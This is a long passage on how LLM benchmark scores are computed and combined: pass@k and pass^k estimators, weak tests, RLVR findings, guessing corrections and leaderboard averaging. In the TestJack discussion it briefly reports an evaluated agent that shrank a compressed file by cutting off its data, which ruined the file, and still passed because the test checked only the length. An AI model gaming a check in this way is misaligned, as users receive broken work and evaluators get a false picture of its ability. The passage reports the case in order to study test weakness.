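Nobody knows $p$, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way is to generate $k$ programs per problem and record a 1 if any of them passes and a 0 otherwise. This is right on average but noisy. Chen and colleagues generate more programs than they need (200 per problem, for $k$ up to 100) and use all of them. If $c$ of the $n$ programs pass, the calculation goes as follows:

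1. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ programs from the $n$.
2. A choice contains no working program only if all $k$ come from the $n-c$ failures, which can happen in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways.
3. The share of choices with no working program is the second number divided by the first.
4. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

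The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Any particular $k$ of the $n$ programs are $k$ independent attempts, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over every possible choice doesn't change that. The algebra confirms this. The number of passes $c$ follows a binomial distribution, so it equals $j$ with probability $\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. To get the average share of choices with no working program, multiply this probability by the share for $c=j$ and add up the results for every $j$. The identity

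$$\binom{n}{j}\binom{n-j}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{j}$$

cancels the $\binom{n}{k}$ in the denominator and turns each term into

$$(1-p)^k \times \Pr(j \text{ successes in } n-k \text{ attempts})$$

Those probabilities add up to 1, which leaves $(1-p)^k$.

For example, suppose that 3 of 20 programs pass and we want pass@10. The binomial coefficients get very large for bigger samples, so it is easier to cancel terms first:

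$$1 - \frac{\binom{17}{10}}{\binom{20}{10}} = 1 - \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{20 \times 19 \times 18} = 0.895$$

Chen and colleagues showed that estimating $p$ as 3/20 and putting it into the definition underestimates pass@k on average. Here it gives $1-(1-0.15)^{10} = 0.803$. This method is equivalent to drawing ten programs from the pool of 20 and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

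If the true success rate is 0.15, then 0.803 is exactly right, and the shortcut is more accurate than the unbiased formula on this run. But the number of passes would vary between runs of 20, and over many runs the shortcut would average 0.725, while the unbiased formula would average 0.803. The shortcut's underestimate shrinks as $n$ grows, so a lab could raise its model's reported score just by generating more programs.

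Zhao and colleagues don't seem to have used the unbiased formula with extra samples for the SMoRA set. All eight of their pass@1 scores and seven of their eight pass@10 scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, as expected if they counted the problems solved in one attempt and in ten.

### Why pass@1 doesn't determine pass@10

Chen and colleagues give Codex's success rates on three HumanEval problems: `incr_list`, the string-unscrambling problem, and a third that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Ten attempts change these rates as follows:

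| Problem | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| `incr_list` | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sum of odd numbers | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| String unscrambling | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Applying the formula to the mean pass@1 would give $1-(1-0.36)^{10} = 0.99$ instead of 0.63. Extra attempts add little on `incr_list` or the unscrambling problem, and the mean doesn't reflect this. Using the mean also gives an overestimate on the full test. Codex's pass@1 was 28.8%, which would imply a pass@10 of about 97% if all the problems were equally hard for it, but the measured figure was 46.8%.

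The ranking of two models can therefore change as $k$ grows. Suppose model A always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. A scores 0.40 at any $k$. B scores 0.20 with one attempt, 0.36 with two, 0.49 with three and 0.89 with ten, so it ranks above A from $k=3$ onward.

In the SMoRA table, SMoRA and LoRA-64 each solved 31 problems with one attempt. With ten attempts, SMoRA solved 58 and LoRA-64 solved 49. This difference accounts for nearly two-thirds of SMoRA's lead in the six-column average.

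### Someone has to pick the working attempt

Pass@k gives full credit if at least one of $k$ programs works, so it assumes that someone or something can tell which one. Chen and colleagues compare this to an oracle that already knows the unit tests. They report that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 (a table in the same paper gives 72.3%).

Programmers who use a model for autocomplete don't have an oracle. They usually have no tests for a function that doesn't exist yet, and they want to see one suggestion instead of a hundred. Chen and colleagues looked at this case by letting the model's own probabilities do the picking. They used Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions:

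| How Codex-S's answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 37.7% |
| Best of 100 by average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
| Best of 100 by the unit tests | 77.5% |

Generating 100 samples instead of one raised the score by almost 40 points when the tests were used to choose among them, but by only about 7 points when the choice was based on average log-probability. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random, presumably because a total favours short programs.

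A trained verifier can also choose among many candidate solutions to each problem, as Cobbe and colleagues showed on GSM8K. Results for their 6-billion-parameter model improved up to about 400 candidates and then got worse. They think a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Pass@k can't fall this way because an additional attempt never counts against the model.

Pass@k is not specific to programming. Cobbe and colleagues reported the same kind of quantity for GSM8K, called test@N, which is the percentage of problems solved at least once in $N$ guesses. Similarly, a table could report only pass@1 for HumanEval. In the SMoRA set, the model gets ten attempts at code and one at maths because those are the usual protocols for the two tests, so a higher number in the pass@10 column is not evidence that the model is better at code than at maths.

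### Temperature

The best sampling temperature depends on $k$. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the temperature $T$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$, it picks the less likely one about 15% of the time at $T=0.8$ and about once in a thousand times at $T=0.2$. If that token leads to the only working program, a hundred attempts at a low temperature are little better than one. At temperature 0 the attempts should all be identical, so pass@100 equals pass@1.

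Chen and colleagues found that one Codex model did best at temperature 0.2 for a single attempt ($k=1$) and 0.8 for a hundred ($k=100$). Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, tried four temperatures on a wide range of models, and the same settings were best for most of them. Codex-S did best at temperature 0 for one attempt and 1 for a hundred.

As a result, the pass@1 and pass@100 in one row of a table may come from the same model sampled at two different temperatures, and no single temperature would produce both scores. If a paper uses one temperature throughout, either the small-$k$ or the large-$k$ score will be lower than it could be.

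### When every attempt has to work

Retries are fine for code that a programmer can test before using it. They are much less useful to a shop whose AI agent handles refunds, because the customer gets whatever the agent does the first time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a stricter metric for such work. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, so it demands of repeated attempts what step-wise exact match demands of the steps in one solution. For a single problem it equals $p^k$, and the unbiased estimate from $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

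$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@1 and pass^1 are equal. As $k$ grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. Model A, which always solves the same 40% of problems, scores 0.40 on both metrics for every $k$. Model B, which has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, has a pass@10 of 0.89 and a pass^10 of about one in ten million.

τ-bench tests agents on simulated conversations with customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Even so, 25% is far more than it would get if every task had a 61% success rate, since $0.61^8$ is about 2%. It must have been quite reliable on some tasks and bad at others.

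Newer agents are still inconsistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on pass@1 and 47.53% on pass^20. Kimi-K3 trailed it by nine points on pass@1 (57.37%) but by 30 points on pass^20 (17.60%). Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.93% every time, so a reader who saw just one of those two figures would badly misjudge the model.

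Both estimators assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels an order on its first try, it can't be tested fairly on cancelling the same order again. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt for this reason. HumanEval rarely has this problem, since most of its functions just take an input and return an output.

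### Programs that pass but don't work

So far, this section has treated programs that pass the tests as correct. But HumanEval has fewer than ten tests for a typical problem, and a wrong program can pass them all. In one problem, the function must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The function still passed all of HumanEval's tests for that problem.

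Liu and colleagues found this error with EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and asked it for about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about a thousand more. For roughly half of the problems, they also wrote rules about which inputs were valid, so that no program would fail on an input it wasn't meant to handle. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

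Almost every score fell, and some models changed places. These are the percentages of problems solved with one attempt at temperature 0:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

The reference solutions had mistakes as well. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of the 164, including a date checker that rejects 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. A later study, *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), ran all the original solutions on the HumanEval+ tests, and 21 failed.

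Weak tests can inflate pass@k more at larger $k$, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If a model can't solve a problem at all but 2% of its programs pass the tests anyway, it scores 2% at $k=1$, 18% at $k=10$ and 87% at $k=100$. When Liu and colleagues switched to the stricter tests, Vicuna-13B, a weak model, lost 1.4 points at $k=1$ and 8.1 at $k=100$. CodeLlama-34B showed the opposite pattern, losing 8.9 points at $k=1$ and 5.6 at $k=100$. With a hundred attempts, a stronger model often finds a correct program too, so false passes raise its score less.

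The same problem limits what anyone can gain by retrying until the tests pass. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$ and is a false pass with probability $q$. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

however many attempts it takes. With $p$ at 5% and $q$ at 2%, this is 71%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produce more false passes on HumanEval, so no number of retries will bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When they counted a false pass as costly, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

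The best models now score 95% or more on the original HumanEval, and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the test, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that five recent models, given one attempt per problem, still failed 3% to 12% of the time on 24 HumanEval problems checked with the EvalPlus tests. Most of the mistakes were ordinary, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

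Weak tests remain a serious problem on the harder benchmarks that have replaced HumanEval, such as SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real issues in existing software. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write fixes that looked plausible but were wrong, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent fell to fifth place.

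The rate was higher still in *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks individually. An AI agent read each task and solution, looked for requirements that the solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent confirmed that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong, and the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, the agent being evaluated had to make a compressed file smaller. It cut off the end of the data, which ruined the file, but it passed because the official test checked only the length.

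These corrected scores are probably a little too low. Language models decided what each task required, and the study re-examined only the passes, so it could only lower scores. Tests can also reject good work. *Vibe Coding* mentions an audit of hard problems that were not solved consistently over 64 runs. The audit found material defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

### What pass@k shows about reinforcement learning

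Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k to study what models learn from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a popular training method. In RLVR, a model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This clearly raises pass@1, but it is an open question whether the model learns to solve new problems or only gets more consistent at those it could already solve with enough attempts.

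In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using tests that included GSM8K and HumanEval+. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. In a separate experiment, training moved the model away from B's pattern and towards A's, raising pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while lowering pass@256.

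Cobbe and colleagues saw something similar in 2021 with ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K. With longer training, test@1 kept improving but test@100 dropped, because the model became overconfident and its guesses became less varied.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR mostly makes existing solutions easier to find. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled model scored well above its starting model at every $k$ tested.

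One objection is that a large $k$ rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible numbers has a 92% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The starting model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, though it could matter more elsewhere. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, a metric that accounts for how reliably a model solves each problem, and finds that this metric ranks RLVR methods differently from both pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$.

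*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) points out that pass@k at large $k$ also depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. At $k=256$, a problem that a model solves 5% of the time is almost certain to count as solved, so raising that rate to 90% adds almost nothing. But if the rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 on that problem drops from 92% to 23%. A model can therefore become much more useful in practice while its pass@256 gets worse.

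*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on such rarely solved problems. This may be because training samples few attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues sampled eight at each training step. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, so training usually has no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the rare solution even less likely. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems preserved more of the rare solutions.

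Some reported crossovers may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that to establish a crossover, a study must show that the trained model has a statistically significant lead at a small $k$ and a significant deficit at a larger one, on the same problems. It also reports that the length limit sometimes cuts off starting models more often than trained ones, in one case on 30.6% of the starting model's outputs. Because unfinished answers count as failures, this could exaggerate the benefit of training at small $k$. The paper also disputes that a problem's original success rate determines how training affects it.

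The curves do not always cross. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. The final model scored higher than the model trained only on examples at every $k$ measured, with 96.3% against 85.7% at $k=256$. It solved 33 problems that the earlier model never solved in 256 attempts, and missed only one that the earlier model solved. The gap began to narrow, from 13.0 points at $k=128$ to 10.6 at $k=256$, but by then the final model had little room to improve, with only 11 problems left to solve.

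## Putting scores with different floors and ceilings on one scale

A hypothetical model gets any single task right 70% of the time, whether the task is recalling a fact, doing one step of a calculation or writing a short function. On four-option questions, it recalls 70% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it scores 70 + 30/4 = 77.5%. On five-step problems that need every step to be right, it scores $0.7^5$, or 16.8%. On programming problems where one correct attempt out of ten is enough, it scores $1-0.3^{10}$, which is nearly 100%. The three scores average 64.8%.

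Now suppose the model improves in equal steps of 30 points per act:

| Right per act | Four-option questions | Five-step problems | Pass@10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 32.5% |
| 40% | 55.0% | 1.0% | 99.4% | 51.8% |
| 70% | 77.5% | 16.8% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The average rises by 19 points, then 13, then 35. Someone who saw only that column would think progress had slowed and then sped up, although the model improved evenly throughout.

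### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Temperature in kelvins and time in seconds are both measured on ratio scales.

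Scale types differ in how the numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only $ax+b$, and a ratio scale only $ax$, with $a$ positive in both cases.

Averaging requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a teacher codes "poor", "fair" and "good" as 1, 2 and 3. A student with two fairs and a student with one poor and one good both average 2. If the teacher codes "good" as 10 instead, the order of the grades stays the same, but the second student averages 5.5.

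Averaging across several tests needs something more, namely a common unit. If model A beats model B by $d_1$ points on one test and by $d_2$ on another (either can be negative), A has the higher average when $d_1+d_2>0$. With different units for the two tests, the condition becomes

$$a_1d_1+a_2d_2>0$$

and the answer can change. The zero points don't appear in the condition, because they cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

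In the table above, the multiple-choice column is an interval scale of the model's reliability per act, because each improvement adds 22.5 points. The other two columns are only ordinal.

### Does AI capability have a scale at all?

For real models, nobody knows the reliability per act, or whether a single such number exists. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale. The argument has four premises:

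1. Claims such as "progress is accelerating" or "this model was a big leap" compare the sizes of improvements, so they need an interval scale of capability.
2. A benchmark score measures how well a model does on certain questions, but people care about something broader, such as skill at software engineering.
3. A loose link between score and skill is enough to carry over the order of two models. Carrying over the size of the gap takes a link that is close to a law of nature.
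4. No existing measure of AI has such a link to capability.

Under the second premise, a benchmark score is still a valid measure of the share of questions a model answered correctly. A model that scores 20% answered twice as many questions correctly as a model that scores 10% on the same benchmark.

For the third premise, Lewis compares running with football. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because running time is nearly the same thing as speed. But a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Similarly, if one student gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

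The fourth premise is the most contested. Lewis points out that how much a given score matters depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, so almost all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and improving the rate would matter much less.

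More elaborate measures don't escape this problem, in Lewis's view. Elo ratings measure the odds of beating an opponent, and statistical models of ability get their intervals from the curve that the modeller assumes. Lewis also doubts that capability is proportional to the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR, though these seem more promising because they are in minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible, but admits that the example favours his argument, because on the 80% horizon the same update was only about 40% as large as everything before it.

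An earlier post, Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, attributes the problem to how people choose the questions. If a benchmark includes many questions of similar difficulty, a small improvement in the model produces a big jump in the score. For example, if a model suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, it might have become much better at maths, or it might have learned one trick that all 60 needed. Vaintrob doubts that averaging many benchmarks removes such distortions, since benchmarks tend to resemble one another. Twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might provide about as much evidence as three independent observations.

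Readers made several replies to the two posts:

- **Temperature had the same problem.** Different kinds of thermometer gave scales that agreed only at the points where people forced them to agree, and science still arrived at a settled scale. Lewis discusses this history too, but notes that AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling to calibrate against.
- **Straight trends tend to stay straight.** If a score has risen in a straight line so far, one can extend the line without knowing what the units mean. This is reasonable for predicting the score, but it doesn't say how much more capable the model will be.
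- **Humans can serve as the yardstick.** One can report the share of people a model outperforms on a task that matters. This is easy to interpret, but a percentile is still a position in an order.

Lewis also accepts a more practical defence of averaging. Survey researchers routinely average answers on an ordinal scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the average for one statement is clearly higher than for another, people usually agree with it more, even though a difference of 0.4 on the scale has no exact meaning. Rough comparisons of gaps can be meaningful too. Most people would accept that the difference in how democratic North Korea and the United States are is larger than the difference between the United States and Iceland, even without a unit of democracy.

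I think the argument is right about the size of improvements but is a much weaker objection to rankings, and the SMoRA results are a good example.

SMoRA beats five of the seven other methods in all six columns of the table, so it stays ahead of those five under any rescaling that keeps the order within each column and any positive weights. Its leads over LoRA-64 and SMEAR could change with the rescaling or weights, because each of them beats it in one column.

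Some researchers avoid the problem by not averaging. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 22 challenges with 95 sub-tasks. They encouraged metrics suited to each task and chose not to average the results into a single score.

### Correcting for guesses

The guessing floor is the score a model gets by answering at random. It is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K and HumanEval, where there are no options to pick from. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest on a test with floor $f$, its score is

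$$s = k + (1-k)f$$

Solving for $k$ gives the usual correction, here in percentages:

$$\text{corrected score} = 100 \times \frac{s-f}{100-f}$$

The model in the thought experiment scored 77.5% on four-option questions. The correction gives 52.5/75, or 70%, which is its true reliability.

A real model can sometimes narrow down the options without being able to pick the right one. If it can always rule out one wrong option out of four but has to guess among the other three, it scores 33.3% on average, which the correction turns into 11.1%. That 11.1% is not the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, because it has to guess on every question.

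The correction can reverse a ranking. Take two models, A and B:

| | MMLU | GSM8K | Raw average | MMLU, corrected | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44 | 30 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 27.7 |
| Model B | 35 | 40 | 37.5 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

B leads on the raw average and A leads after the correction. The reason is easier to see if one writes the corrected MMLU score as

$$\frac{100}{75}(s-25) = \frac{4}{3}s - 33.3$$

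Subtracting the same 33.3 points from every model doesn't affect the ranking, but multiplying MMLU scores by 4/3 can. A's lead of 9 points on MMLU becomes 12, which is more than B's lead of 10 on GSM8K. Correcting for guesses therefore produces the same ranking as keeping the raw scores and raising MMLU's weight by a third.

In the SMoRA table, three of the six columns consist of four-option questions. Correcting those columns for the 25% expected from guessing lowers SMoRA's average from 36.66 to 27.25 and LoRA-64's from 35.24 to 25.67. All eight methods stay in the same order.

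### Other ways to rescale

Min-max rescaling sets the lowest score on each test to 0 and the highest to 100:

$$100 \times \frac{s-\min}{\max-\min}$$

It preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a test. The weakness is that two models determine the scale for all the others. With only A and B in the comparison, each gets 100 on one test and 0 on the other, so they tie. If a weak model joins with 30 on MMLU and 10 on GSM8K, A leads B by 83.3 to 67.9. If a strong model with 80 and 60 joins instead, B leads A by 16.7 to 10.0. Neither A nor B has changed. (Using fixed end points avoids this, and the guessing correction is just min-max rescaling with end points of 25 and 100.)

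A z-score is the distance from the average model, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{s-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Z-scores also preserve relative gaps within a test, and they give every test the same spread. They depend less on the two extreme models, but adding a model still changes every score. A and B tie when they are alone, and adding each of the same two models shifts the ranking in the same direction as before. Equal spread is also a drawback when the models hardly differ on a test, because chance differences of a question or two count as much as large differences on other tests.

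Log-odds replace a score with the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

$$\ln\frac{s}{100-s}$$

Converting scores to log-odds keeps their order within a test but stretches both ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes the odds, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49:1 to 99:1. That makes sense if halving the error rate is the progress that matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links scores to an estimated capability through the corresponding S-shaped curve. But log-odds also magnify the effect of a few faulty questions near the ceiling, and scores of 0% and 100% become infinite.

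The geometric mean combines $n$ scores by multiplying them and taking the $n$th root:

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean compares models by ratios, so doubling every score on one test leaves the ranking unchanged. This solves the problem of units if every test has a true zero. It also favours models with balanced scores, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero. GPT-3, for example, solved no HumanEval problems, so its geometric mean over the three tests is 0 whatever it scores on the other two.

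These are the results for A and B:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Can a new model change old scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 37.0 | 37.5 | no |
| Average after guessing correction | 27.7 | 26.7 | no |
| Min-max | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Z-scores | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Log-odds, raw scores | −0.54 | −0.51 | no |
| Log-odds after guessing correction | −0.96 | −1.14 | no |
| Geometric mean, raw scores | 36.3 | 37.4 | no |
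| Geometric mean after guessing correction | 27.6 | 23.1 | no |

For this pair, the guessing correction matters more than the averaging method. B leads without the correction and A leads with it, whether the scores are combined with an ordinary average, log-odds or the geometric mean. Log-odds and the geometric mean need care after the correction, because a model that scores at or below the floor has a corrected score of zero or less.

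### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known use of the guessing correction was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched in 2023 to test open models under identical conditions. The first version averaged raw scores from tests that included MMLU and GSM8K. Staff confirmed that the scores were raw in reply to Abulaphia's question *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* The second version introduced the correction in June 2024 and replaced all the tests.

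Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that models had reached human level on MMLU and that some of the data used for fine-tuning contained GSM8K problems. A fault in how the leaderboard ran GSM8K also stopped a model's output at a colon, which cut off many wordy answers and gave some good models a score of 0.

The six new tests included GPQA, a set of four-option science questions at PhD level, and the hardest problems from MATH. On raw scores, GPQA looked easier than MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The correction reversed this, because most models scored close to chance on GPQA. The correction also widened the gaps between models. Llama-3-70B had a corrected GPQA score of 19.67 before Meta trained it to follow instructions and 4.92 afterwards. That drop of almost 15 points was about 11 points on the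 raw scale.

Hugging Face illustrates the effect on rankings with two invented models. The first scores 0 on a test with free-form answers and 52 on a test with two options, and the second scores 10 and 40. The first model leads on raw averages, by 26 to 25. After the correction, its 52 becomes 4, for an average of 2. The second model's 40 is below the floor of 50, so the formula gives −20 and an average of −5. The correction alone therefore leaves the first model ahead. Hugging Face then replaced the negative score with 0, on the reasonable ground that a score below the floor is bad luck, and this reversed the ranking by raising the second model's average to 5.

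The correction multiplies a benchmark's weight by $100/(100-f)$, where $f$ is the percentage score expected from random guessing, so the added weight depends on the number of answer options and not on difficulty. A two-option test counts double, a four-option test counts a third more and a ten-option test a ninth more. The MATH problems were among the hardest on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they have a floor of zero and gained no weight. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, was therefore only partly right when she said in an interview for InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the correction gives more weight to harder benchmarks, where models score close to random.

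The floor can be hard to determine. MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, has parts with different numbers of options, so Hugging Face corrected each part separately, as staff explained to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*. In one part, the number of options varies from two to five between questions. recojt asked about this in *Normalization for MuSR object placement* and was told that the leaderboard treated every question as having five, which sets the floor too low. If half the questions had two options and half had five, a model that guessed would score 35%, and the correction would give it almost 19% instead of zero.

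The overhaul moved some models by as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, though this reflects the new tests as well as the correction. The second version lasted less than a year. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired, and recommended specialised leaderboards run by the community. One user complained that independent developers had lost the place to compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated.

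### Wrong reference answers

The guessing correction assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If some reference answers are wrong, a perfect model loses points on those questions, so the ceiling is below 100%.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have a wrong reference answer, some have no correct option or more than one, and others are too unclear to answer. Virology had by far the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked. A perfect model would probably still match the reference on some of the unclear questions, so the ceiling on MMLU should be a little above 93.5%.

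Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did the same for GSM8K and released a cleaned test called GSM8K-Platinum. They ran leading models on the test problems and inspected the 219 that at least one model got wrong. They removed 110 problems, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, and corrected the reference answers to 10 others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had tied on GSM8K with 45 errors each, but on GSM8K-Platinum Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17.

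One can include a ceiling $c$ in the correction:

$$100 \times \frac{s-f}{c-f}$$

A model with 92% on MMLU gets a rescaled score of 89.3 if the ceiling is 100%, 95.7 if it is 95% and 97.1 if it is 94%. A lower ceiling increases the weight of the test, as a higher floor does. The ceiling is an estimate, and models can exceed it. For example, a model that has seen the test questions in training may have memorised the wrong answers in the answer key too. Removing the faulty questions is better because nobody has to guess how a perfect model would have answered them.

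### Scores near the ceiling

A test is saturated when leading models score too close to its ceiling for it to separate them. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are all saturated or nearly so. Wang and colleagues' multi-agent system already averages 93.5% across the three using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

To estimate roughly how much room is left, suppose the ceiling is 95% on MMLU and 100% on HumanEval. On GSM8K, 43 of Claude's 45 errors disappeared when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the test, which suggests a ceiling of about 97%. A perfect model would then average a little over 97%, so no future model could beat this 2024-based system by more than about four points.

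When scores are near the ceiling, chance differences on a few problems matter. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points on that test and 0.2 points in an average of three tests, so a half-point difference between two averages could reflect just two or three programming problems. Large differences in ability can also disappear from the scores, as they did for Claude and Llama on the original GSM8K. Lewis warns that a flattening curve on a saturated test is not evidence that AI progress is slowing, because scores have to level off as they approach 100%.

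If an average includes saturated tests and a harder one, the saturated tests add nearly the same number to every model's total, so the harder test determines the ranking. Min-max rescaling and z-scores instead magnify the small differences on saturated tests. Suppose all the models solve between 1,280 and 1,282 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Min-max rescaling stretches that two-problem difference to the full range from 0 to 100, giving it as much influence as a 50-point gap between the best and worst models on another test.

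Rescaling can't recover differences that a test doesn't detect, so benchmark designers have mostly responded with harder questions. Nissim and colleagues give MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, as examples. When Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to harder tests in 2024, the top model averaged 43.02 out of 100.

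## Weights, overlap and sampling error in an average

Rescaling changes how much a test counts without anyone having to mention weights. Every average also has explicit weights. If a model scores $s_j$ on test $j$, its composite score is

$$C = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1.

### Macro-averages and micro-averages

A macro-average gives every test the same weight, so MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval count for a third each. A micro-average pools all the items and takes the share that the model got right. This weights each test by its number of items $n_j$:

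$$w_j = \frac{n_j}{\sum_i n_i}$$

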